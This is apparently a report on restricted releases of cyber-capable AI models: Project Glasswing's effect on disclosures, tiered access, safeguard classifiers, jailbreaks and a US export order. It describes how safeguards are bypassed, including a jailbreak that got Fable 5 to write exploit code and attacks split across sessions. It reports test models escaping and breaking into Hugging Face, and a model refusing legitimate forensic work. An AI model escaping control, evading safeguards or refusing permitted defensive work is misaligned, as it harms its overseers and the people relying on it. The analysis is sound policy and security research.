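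Another version of the objection is that the model was not capable enough to need withholding. The security company Aisle's results with small public models seem to support this, but Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that Aisle's researchers gave those models the sections of code that contained the flaws. Spencer Whitman of the AI security firm Gray Swan replied that the hard part is finding a weak point in millions of lines of code and then proving that it can be exploited, and that Mythos Preview reportedly did both by itself. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, thought that smaller models might achieve comparable results if their users had more skill and better tools. If so, the restriction mainly kept the ability from people without that skill, whom a public release would have helped most. For example, Anthropic engineers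 with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

The AI Security Institute, which has nothing to sell, measured a clear improvement over earlier models, and this answers the charge that Anthropic invented the danger. The institute's tests cannot show why Anthropic restricted the model, and a company can have both good safety reasons and good business reasons for the same decision. The motive would have mattered less if Anthropic had published a rule for withholding models, because outsiders could have checked whether the model met the conditions. Anthropic stated in the system card that its policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction. The company made the decision at its own discretion and could reverse it the same way. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable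 AI Lab, told Fortune he was most struck by how much everyone depended on the judgment of a few private actors "who aren't accountable to the public".

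## What Project Glasswing did to software flaws and attacks

The value of Glasswing depends on whether its members fixed flaws before attackers could use them. Part of the evidence is in the public records of vulnerabilities that companies disclose in their products. These records usually give a CVE number, the date and the severity, and often name the finder. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, combined about 177,000 of them with two catalogs of flaws that attackers have used, and compared companies that had Claude Mythos Preview with companies that did not.

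### How the comparison works

The 13 firms with access are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Other AI tools were improving at the same time, so comparing these firms' disclosures before and after the launch would not isolate Glasswing's effect. Mosk therefore used difference-in-differences, which takes the growth in disclosures at firms with access and subtracts the growth at firms without it. If disclosures had doubled in both groups, the estimated effect would be zero.

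The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of cheap home routers. Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could join Glasswing. This makes them a useful comparison, but it also leaves the users of their products less protected. The firms did have Chinese AI models, the best of which scored 21.4 on a US government test of writing exploits, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview. The study therefore measures the effect of adding Mythos Preview to other AI tools, which is smaller than the effect of having AI instead of none.

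The comparison covers the six months before and the six months after the launch. It assumes that without Glasswing, disclosures in both groups would have grown by the same percentage. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups did not clearly diverge in the months before the partners got the model. Mosk also reran the comparison with a false launch date of April 2025, a year before the real one, and found no effect.

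A second group consists of 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, that were not named partners at the launch. They resemble the Glasswing firms more closely. Some may have joined when Anthropic expanded the program on June 2, so comparisons with them end in May.

### More than twice as many disclosures

Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm per month on a base of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which allow more damage than the median flaw, rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without a password or any help from the victim roughly doubled.

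Disclosures rose about as much for flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file, as they did for memory errors. AI is especially good at finding memory errors because a crash confirms them automatically, so the increase was not limited to flaws that are easy for AI to find.

CVE dates suggest that the firms were publishing recently found flaws, not old ones they had known about for months. A firm normally reserves a CVE number when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, and the median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22. The number of disclosures that had waited more than three months hardly changed. This evidence is not conclusive, since a firm that finds a flaw itself may reserve the CVE number only once the patch is ready.

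The next table gives the raw monthly averages for a Glasswing firm, before subtracting any growth elsewhere.

| Who found the flaw | Before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own team | 4 | 32 |
| Someone outside the firm | 18 | 54 |
| Not stated | 7 | 30 |
| All flaws | 29 | 116 |

The total quadrupled, much more than the 120 percent rise Mosk estimated. The two figures differ mainly because Mosk's estimate averages the firms' percentage growth, so a small firm counts as much as Microsoft. Most of the raw increase came from Microsoft and Google. Between June and September, Microsoft published about 590 flaws a month and Google about 670, while each had averaged 100 or fewer before the launch. The Linux Foundation's count barely changed, and JPMorganChase published no flaws in either period. When Mosk used a method that gives more weight to firms with many flaws, disclosures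 roughly tripled relative to the Chinese firms.

The eightfold rise in flaws found by the firms' own teams is the best sign that access to the model mattered, since those teams used it. But those flaws make up only about a third of the increase. Outsiders account for a larger share, and few of them can have had access to Mythos Preview. Most of the additional outside reports came from people who had no credited finds in 2024. This fits the Linux maintainers' account of many new people reporting flaws they had found with ordinary AI tools. If such people prefer to search famous American products over Chinese routers, part of the 120 percent has nothing to do with Glasswing.

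A simpler count shows the same surge. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that notable organizations published around 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the model's announcement. This count has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of Mythos Preview from other causes. Epoch AI points to one other possible cause, a similar OpenAI program called Daybreak.

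### Doubts about the cause

Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers as partners. These companies have big security teams and can afford every AI tool on the market. They could also use public models from Anthropic and OpenAI that the Chinese firms could not, including several released during the study.

Mosk checked the effect of one of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Allowing for a separate jump in disclosures that month leaves an increase of about 63 percent for Mythos Preview. This correction probably goes too far, because it attributes March's rise to the older model even though the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview that month. A reasonable estimate is that Mythos Preview raised disclosures by between 60 and 120 percent, though the influence of OpenAI's models is still unknown.

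The comparison with the 26 non-Chinese firms gives a smaller increase of about 40 percent. This estimate is also less certain, because it passes one standard statistical test and narrowly fails another. Timing probably explains much of the difference, because this comparison includes only April and May, when the Glasswing firms had not yet pulled far ahead of the Chinese firms either.

Some of the 26 may also have had the model all along, since Anthropic did not name most of the first members. The comparison group of firms without access includes Cloudflare, a security and networking company, but Anthropic described Cloudflare's results with the model on May 22. Cloudflare publishes too few flaws to have changed the estimate by itself. If several other firms in the group also had access, the true effect is larger than 40 percent.

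The Chinese comparison has a different weakness. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days and forbids sharing the details with most foreign organizations. If the authorities had begun to hold back more flaws in April, the Glasswing firms would have seemed to pull ahead for that reason alone. Mosk found no sign of this, since Chinese companies published 62 flaws per month in their own products after the launch, up from 46 before. But that count would miss any flaws the government kept out of every public database.

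Thirteen firms is also a very small sample, so one unusual company can shift the average. Leaving out Google lowers the estimated increase in disclosures to about 100 percent, and leaving out the Linux Foundation raises it to about 140 percent. Tests designed for small numbers of firms still indicate that the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The results on attacks are much less certain.

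### Speed of repair

Many new findings could have slowed repairs. To measure this, Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the software's makers. The program records when it reported each flaw and publishes an advisory once a fix is out. Relative to other companies, the Glasswing firms took no longer to fix these flaws than before, though the margin of error allows for a slowdown of at most about 13 percent.

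Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, which package software from many sources, then shipped fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws in a median of one day, the same as before.

These results cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. A company also has good reason to fix the flaws that outsiders report first, because the outsiders may publish them. Flaws that its own staff find with Mythos Preview can wait longer without anyone outside the company noticing. The repair times are therefore weak evidence of whether companies kept up with everything the model found.

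The study also has no data on whether users installed the patches. This is a serious gap because many organizations were slow to patch before Mythos Preview, as WannaCry and the Verizon figures showed. More disclosures do not always mean more work for users, since Microsoft delivers many fixes in one monthly update. But according to Anthropic, a recent Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. A cautious administrator has to test such a release before installing it.

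### A smaller share exploited, but as many attacks

Disclosure can also help attackers. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not measurably change, however, so the smaller share does not show that Glasswing prevented most attacks.

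The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if the number they exploit stays the same. Suppose a company publishes 100 flaws in a month, and attackers exploit 2 of them. The next month it gets a better model and publishes 300 flaws, and attackers again exploit 2. The share has fallen by two thirds, from 2 percent to 0.67 percent, only because the company published more flaws. Customers face as many exploited flaws as before. If the model had prevented attacks, the number of exploited flaws would have fallen too, say from 2 to 1.

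The share of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited seems to have fallen because the firms disclosed more flaws. According to Mosk, they together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch, while their total disclosures rose by at least two thirds. A two-thirds rise would by itself reduce the exploited share by 40 percent. The estimated fall was larger, but 40 percent is well within its margin of error. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

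The share would have fallen in this way even if the model had stopped no attacks. Companies often learn of a zero-day because someone is already attacking with it, so those flaws count as exploited from the start. Flaws that a model finds by reading code don't need an attack to be discovered, so adding many of them lowers the zero-day share almost automatically. Most of the measured decline was in zero-days.

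The evidence on the number of attacks is also limited. It comes from the comparison with the 26 non-Chinese firms, so it covers only flaws published up to May and excludes the much larger number disclosed from June onward. It can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. The comparison with Chinese firms adds little because researchers are slow to detect attacks on those firms' products. They typically find the first evidence of exploitation 175 days after a flaw is published, compared with the same day for the Glasswing firms.

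Even so, the result answers one objection to finding and publishing so many flaws, because no large wave of attacks followed. This was despite the new flaws scoring as high as earlier ones on a widely used system for predicting exploitation, and public exploit code for the firms' flaws growing about as fast as disclosures. Attackers may have had more openings than they had time to use. In that case, attacks could increase if AI makes them easier to carry out, particularly against users who have not installed the patches.

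Any preventive effect might appear only later, because before the launch attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September. If exploits typically last for years, as RAND found, fixing flaws for half a year would remove only some of what attackers already held. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so a drop to three or even two would be hard to tell from chance in so short a period. The study's data can be updated, and another year or two of records would be a much better test of whether the head start prevented attacks.

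### Where outside researchers went

Large software companies have long relied on outside researchers to find some of the flaws in their software, and many pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for each valid report. Most of these researchers could not use Mythos Preview, and after April they competed with security teams that could. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024.

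Researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month, but they reported more of them elsewhere. They reported 57 percent fewer flaws in the Glasswing firms' software than expected, based on researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other companies outside China. Companies that Anthropic had left out may have gained some protection, because skilled people had more reason to search their code.

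The change was small, about one fewer flaw every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on the Glasswing firms' software. Some of it may be unrelated to the model, because these researchers were already finding gradually fewer flaws in that software during 2025. Newcomers more than made up for the people who moved on, so the firms did not run short of outside help. The study has no data on what bounties paid, so it can't show whether the work became less rewarding.

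### Found but not published

On May 22, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in a month. Mosk's main estimate implies that the 13 firms disclosed only about 470 extra flaws a month, of any severity. If the two figures were comparable, companies would be publishing less than a twentieth of what they found.

The 10,000 figure includes flaws found by several dozen organizations outside Mosk's 13, and it counts discoveries, while the 470 counts publications, which normally wait for a patch. The 470 is also a cautious figure, since the 13 firms' raw disclosures rose from about 380 a month to about 1,500. The 10,000 may be too high, because no one has publicly checked the partners' severity ratings and the model overstated the severity of many flaws in Anthropic's own open-source scans.

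Many flaws also never appear in public records such as CVEs, even after a company has fixed them. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with the model, 400 of them serious. It published no CVEs in April or May and only about one a month over the summer. Cloudflare runs much of its software on its own machines, and companies often publish nothing about flaws in such systems because customers have no patch to install.

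Organizations that employ their own programmers can fix flaws quickly. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Publicly released models can also help organizations fix many flaws. Anthropic says business customers used one, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. By November, Anthropic knew of fewer than a third as many patches for all the flaws it had reported to open-source projects.

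Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these had received a high or critical rating so far. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the count is "based on survey data from only a subset of Glasswing partners". The company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

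For comparison, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 CVEs published worldwide between January and early November. Most of the 129,000 flaws therefore cannot have entered the public record as separate CVEs. Some are waiting for a patch, some are in private systems, and companies may have fixed others quietly. Outsiders can't tell how many belong to each group. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that they can measure only the open-source part of the program.

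Reviewing and patching the flaws has a large backlog. By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14 percent. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow soon. By November the share was no higher, though the later figure includes less serious flaws and many new reports. Most findings have not reached a maintainer. Of the 37,966 candidate flaws that Claude models had found by November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376, about one in six, according to Anthropic's dashboard.

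The security company VulnCheck considers these results a failure. It counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in early September, while the total number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000. This comparison is too harsh, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches. Cornelißen checked the criticism against the dashboard and also found it only partly justified. Still, repairs are slow even by Anthropic's own numbers.

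VulnCheck has a stronger point about quality. In October, Anthropic launched a service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request and leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, have published 34 of its reports. They decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, accepted 6 as low in severity and had yet to assess the other 9. Anthropic says 94.2 percent of findings are valid, but that figure is based on the findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that a maintainer does not intend to fix. Curl is only one project and is unusually well tested, so its results may be worse than average.

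Attackers have exploited 2 of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. One is in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and the other is in a small file-sharing server. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws in time. Attackers exploit only about 1 percent of all published flaws within three months, so a low number would be normal even without those fixes.

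Between early September and early November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding sits unreported, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first. Anthropic updates the ledger in large, irregular batches, so many of these duplicates may be older than they look. But if other people are finding the same flaws within months, some may be attackers, and the roughly 30,000 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed become riskier the longer they wait.

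## From defenders to the public: Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

Glasswing's first partners had nine weeks with Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class. In the autumn OpenAI and Google also gave their strongest new models to selected users first, but only days before the public got them. All three companies now depend mainly on tiered access to keep dangerous hacking abilities from the public.

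### From 63 days to none

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. The same day, it gave Glasswing's partners Mythos 5, which *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

OpenAI announced on September 1 that it would limit the hacking abilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Two days later it opened the model to a limited set of organizations in Daybreak, its program for defenders, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month began to get it the next day, according to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

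Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. At first, only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts could use it, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) accompanied the wider release on October 13.

| Restricted model | Public model | First defenders or testers | First public access | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
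| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 | April 7 | June 9 | 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | September 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 | October 13 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | November 9 | 0 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. Fable 5 was a newer model than Mythos Preview, while OpenAI and Google each released the same model its first users already had. Outside firms had also tested Astra before September 3. "Public" here means available to anyone who pays, and having to pay would do little to deter criminals.

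Only the first of these periods is longer than the 43-day median patching time in Verizon's study. Thirteen days may be enough for a company to find and fix a flaw in a service it runs on its own computers. If customers have to install the fix themselves, many will still be exposed when the public version of the model arrives.

Astra's single day of early access can't have helped defenders much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes starting with a limited set of organizations and "full production cyber safeguards", so these organizations probably had no more hacking ability on September 3 than paying customers got on September 4. Google's two weeks of early access were partly a final test, since the company planned to gather testers' feedback before releasing Argon widely. Any lasting advantage defenders gain from these launches comes from the abilities that the public versions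 still block.

### How Fable 5 hands over a request

Fable 5 relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what a user asks and what the model produces. If a classifier detects a potentially harmful task, it stops Fable 5 from answering, passes the request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. The classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing one.

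Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts cybersecurity requests by how dangerous they look. A request to build a chain of exploits is clearly harmful, while a request to find vulnerabilities is ambiguous because a defender could have sent it. The classifiers block both, along with a "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

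The margin protects against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks move the boundary only slightly, so with a wide margin, a user who gets just past it reaches tasks that were harmless.

If the maintainer of the video library from the first section asks Fable 5 to search the library's code for vulnerabilities, Opus 4.8 answers instead and may miss some that the stronger model would find. The maintainer needs access to Mythos 5 to get the stronger model's answer. A criminal who sends the same request also gets Opus 4.8, which is still a capable model.

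### What Astra and Argon refuse

Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

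In expert-led tests, Astra combined previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Results from the security company Irregular were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra broke into none of the fully hardened targets, so it may have crossed OpenAI's threshold only narrowly.

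OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added monitors that can block an answer while the model is writing it. Ordinary users can't use it to search for vulnerabilities at scale or develop chained exploits. Members of a vetting program called Trusted Access for Cyber, also known as Daybreak access, can get a less restricted configuration named Daybreak Blue.

In OpenAI's tests with the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is used to show that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92 percent. For simulated attacks on a defender's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. Daybreak Blue also let it complete every task in finding, analyzing and patching vulnerabilities. Approval does not remove every block, however. In a separate test of arbitrary hacking tasks, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully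 completed only 3.5 percent of requests.

Google described Argon's limits more generally. Argon is supposed to refuse requests that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

### Who gets the fuller versions

OpenAI has favored wider access than Anthropic since April, when it opened its cybersecurity model GPT-5.4-Cyber to a larger audience than Mythos Preview had. The Deep View's *OpenAI expands Mythos rival to wider audience* interpreted this as a divide between safety restraint and competitive pressure. In a plan published that month, OpenAI argued for "democratizing access" to defensive tools among trusted users across society.

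Individuals as well as organizations can now apply to Trusted Access for Cyber. Applicants verify their identity, and each member has to turn on stronger account security before using Daybreak Blue. OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of "alpha testers". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations.

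Google's equivalent, the Fairwind Program, opened on September 2 with another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and a tool that writes and tests patches. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reported more than 650 partners and promised them an "adaptation window" before attackers get similar abilities. Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology. When it released Argon, it said it was adding hundreds more partners.

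Fairwind accepts only organizations. Its conditions, listed in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, include a background check on the applicant's security history and ethical record. A partner may give access only to its own security staff, must track how they use that access, and may not share or resell it.

Anthropic also widened access. In April it chose its partners itself. With Mythos 5.2 in November, organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access through verification programs, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

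### What pulls a model toward release

Companies rarely say they chose a release date because of money or a rival's launch, so part of the explanation has to be inference. The most basic reason to release a model is that withholding it because of its hacking skill means giving up all its other uses too.

Those uses are valuable. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that Google's engineers submitted over 35 percent more AI-written code with Argon, and that the Chrome team finished months of restructuring in weeks. Other software companies would presumably pay for similar gains. Anthropic knew that Fable 5's wide safety margin would frustrate users, but accepted this "in the interest of making the model's other capabilities widely available". An Anthropic representative told Fortune that the company had wanted general access "in a safe manner as soon as we could"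 (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

At least 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions ran without a handover to Opus 4.8, so most customers lose little when the hacking abilities are missing. Tiered access is therefore far more attractive to a company than holding the model back permanently, because the company can sell the model to nearly everyone and still restrict the abilities that worry it most.

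Rivals add to the pressure. OpenAI promoted Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Constellation Research judged that OpenAI had fallen behind the release pace of its rivals and open-weight developers (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Google announced Argon within days of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*).

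Prices are consistent with this. Until the end of November, Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Argon, half the later price and a fifth of Fable 5's price at launch. Google was probably trying to win customers from competitors with this discount. Anthropic also cut the price of its restricted model by about two thirds between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2.

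Defenders are also customers, which creates pressure to widen the restricted tier. Forlini reported that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Google tells organizations that want to join Fairwind to contact their Google Cloud account team, and points those that aren't yet Cloud customers to instructions for getting started, so the program can bring in new business while it protects infrastructure.

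Google had not always planned a separate model for defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI* quoted Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis DeSouza, as saying at the company's 2026 cloud conference that customers "shouldn't expect to see a cyber version that's different". Google later launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. It may have changed its mind because rivals were already selling models for defenders, or because it found that a specialized model worked better or cost less.

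Companies can resist this pull for a time. OpenAI delayed Astra by several weeks, partly because it had paused training after a security incident in July and partly to strengthen the safeguards. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, so better protection also helps explain why it could release the model when it did. Some limits on access have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic planned to return Fable 5 to its regular subscriptions once it had enough computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

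### Defenders whom the safeguards block

OpenAI conceded before Astra's launch that its safeguards would block some legitimate work. It expected "more friction than we ultimately intend" and warned that the monitoring might interrupt even tasks not obviously related to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the limits would also keep some agencies and businesses from fixing vulnerabilities while AI-assisted attacks were increasing.

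The best-known example comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company tried to investigate with a commercial model, but it refused to help with the forensic work, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Forlini identified the models that refused as Anthropic's.

Cisco Talos, the network equipment maker's threat research team, uses this case to argue that defenders face a "safety penalty". An analyst whose model refuses to examine malware has to do the work by hand during an attack, while the attacker can choose a model that doesn't refuse. The team names Fable as an example of a model with stronger hacking skills and tighter restrictions. It advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a less restricted model under their own control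 as a fallback.

The complaint carries some weight because Cisco was one of Glasswing's launch partners and so knew the restricted models too. But the Talos team relies on one incident and gives no refusal rates of its own. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to switch models quickly, as the team acknowledges. A hospital's security staff would probably have lost more time.

Most of the people the safeguards stop could be innocent even at Anthropic's figure of less than 5 percent of sessions, because attackers are rare. As an invented example, suppose one session in 1,000 is an attack, and the classifiers stop 99 percent of attacks and 3 percent of innocent sessions. In 100,000 sessions, they would stop 99 of the 100 attacks and 2,997 innocent sessions. The classifiers would trigger in only 3.1 percent of all sessions, but about 97 percent of the sessions they stopped would be innocent.

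The average also covers many people who never do security work. A team that analyzes malware would trigger the classifiers much more often than an accountant. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra almost never produced a proof-of-concept exploit, which suggests how large the effect on security work can be. A maintainer without Daybreak Blue may therefore find it hard to show that a suspected flaw is dangerous enough to fix first.

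Both companies have offered remedies. Anthropic gives blocked users an answer from a weaker model instead of a plain refusal, and has promised to reduce false alarms. OpenAI wants to make its safeguards more precise and to approve more defenders. But approval helps only those who apply in time, and a small company that discovers an intruder at night can't wait for a background check.

### Attackers who get past them

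Safeguards also fail by letting harmful requests through. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Within days of the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government then issued an export order, and Anthropic took the model offline until July 1.

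Anthropic replied that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work in the safety margin. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration. This is a good argument that the incident did little harm, but weaker evidence about how much protection the safeguards give, because Anthropic did not explain how it prompted the other models, and a known flaw is easier to find again.

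The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says they considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how hard it is to discover. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is right. The scale would help a government tell a minor bypass from one that justifies taking a model offline.

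OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to get around its refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of those about hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks could succeed less often in practice, because the test left out the monitors that OpenAI uses in the released product, or more often, because a real attacker can keep changing a prompt until something works.

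Tests of the whole system were more reassuring. Previously reported jailbreaks produced no working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, and four outside firms found no new jailbreaks serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, but the search had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, which outsiders don't have. OpenAI added protections against the jailbreaks it found and continues to test those protections.

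An attacker can also avoid needing a jailbreak by splitting an attack into steps that each look harmless and spreading them over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI lists this as a threat, and has extended its monitoring of high-risk users to look at more of their activity together. It also lists the theft of approved defenders' accounts, and OpenAI and Google both require stronger login security for that reason. Such rules might not have stopped the group that got into Mythos Preview in April, because one member already had some access through a contractor.

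## The US export order of June 2026 and who gets to be defended

The US export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 also cut off Mythos 5, the less restricted version that Anthropic gave only to vetted defenders. With that order, one government took the model away from everyone who used it, including organizations in allied countries.

### From voluntary review to a ban

On June 2, President Donald Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, developers can give the government such a model up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test. The scheme is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorize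 a mandatory license for new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a license requirement on Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. In a letter dated June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees.

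The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Access returned in stages. On June 26, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners," all US organizations, use Mythos 5 again. The new letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, when Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of Glasswing's members in the US and abroad. The next day, Fable 5 returned worldwide with a stricter classifier, and Anthropic announced that access to both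 models was back, without mentioning those members. Some foreign defenders may therefore have waited longer for Mythos 5 than the foreign public did for Fable 5.

### The stated reason

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter of June 12. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to the technique Amazon's researchers had found for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. It said officials had described the evidence to it only verbally.

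The government gave its fullest public explanation at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later statement that the center's researchers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

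The order was also a poor remedy for a jailbreak. A jailbreak of Fable 5 works just as well for an American criminal, and if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the order would not have stopped Americans from using it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to get around, and only a small number of vetted partners could use it. The order makes more sense as an attempt to keep both models from foreign governments, but then it is unclear why it covered allies.

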